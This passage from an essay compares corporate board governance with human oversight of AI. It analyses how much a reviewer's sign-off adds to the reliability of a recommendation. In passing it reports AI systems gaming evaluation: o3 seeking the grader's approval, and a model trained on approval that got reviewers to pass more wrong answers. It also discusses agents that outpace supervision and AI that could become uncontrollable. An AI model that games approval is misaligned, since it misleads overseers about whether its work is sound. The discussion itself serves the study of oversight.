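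The late version of o3 complicates that view because it behaved as if it had an interest in the grader's approval. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the law might also influence companies run by AI through the money and computing power they need to pursue any goal. This is speculative, and it would not help a board that has already received bad advice from a chatbot. For now, only people and firms can bear the liability.

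Other safeguards also depend on people who have something to lose. An auditor who signs false accounts can lose a licence, and a log is useless if nobody has a reason to read it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends board oversight and independent auditors for companies that develop advanced AI. Those boards and auditors would be checking executives, whom a board can dismiss, which is a more conventional use of corporate governance than supervising an AI system.

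### What a signature is worth

A regulator, a lender or a parent company may be reassured by a note that a person approved the AI system's recommendation. The earlier review formula measures whether a reviewer's overrides improve decisions, but an outsider who sees only the approval needs to know how much it raises the chance that the recommendation is right.

Suppose the system is right with probability p, and the reviewer approves a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Among the answers she approves, the share that are right is

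pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

If the system is right 70% of the time and a director approves 80% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, 82% of the answers she approves are right. If she instead approves 65% of the wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues' reviewers did after the model had been trained on approval, the figure falls to 74%, only slightly above the system's 70% without her. If she approves right and wrong answers equally often, her signature adds no information, even if she seems to have read the board paper carefully.

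Anyone who counts a human sign-off as a safeguard should therefore check whether the reviewer catches wrong answers. A company can test this by giving her old papers, some with planted errors, and no more than her usual time to review them. Until then, her signature shows who is answerable for the decision but is poor evidence that the decision is sound.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may struggle to supervise agents that work at superhuman speed, and that emergency switches and attempts to undo an action may fail. But a board approving an acquisition can usually take another week to decide, unless it accepts someone else's deadline, as Trans Union's directors did.

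### Lacking information and lacking ability

The strongest objection to comparing boards with AI oversight is that directors lack information, whereas people overseeing AI may be unable to understand the information they have. Rural/Metro's directors could have understood everything that RBC hid from them. Once the judge had the emails and the drafts, he could follow how the valuation had fallen. A board's safeguards all depend on somebody, such as an auditor, a rival bidder or a judge, being able to understand the matter when given the papers and enough time. AI researchers are preparing for systems that may reason better than all of those people. Full disclosure would not help then, because nobody could follow what the system disclosed.

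The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues support this objection. Debate clearly helped judges who lacked a text, but it did much less for judges who had the same information as the debaters and lacked only their skill. In Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), Tallarita argues that once AI became uncontrollable it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug", and that only governments can regulate such risks.

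This limits what AI researchers can learn from boards more than what boards can learn from the experiments. Directors today are at a disadvantage mostly because they haven't read every page and managers have left out facts, which puts them in a position close to that of Khan and colleagues' judges. But some boards may already face the harder problem. If the price of a competitor depends on an opaque prediction about how many customers will stay, a second adviser and fuller minutes will not make that prediction easier to check. If the system has no record of similar predictions, directors can still limit their losses in case the prediction is wrong, for example by buying a minority stake first or by making part of the price depend on how many customers stay.
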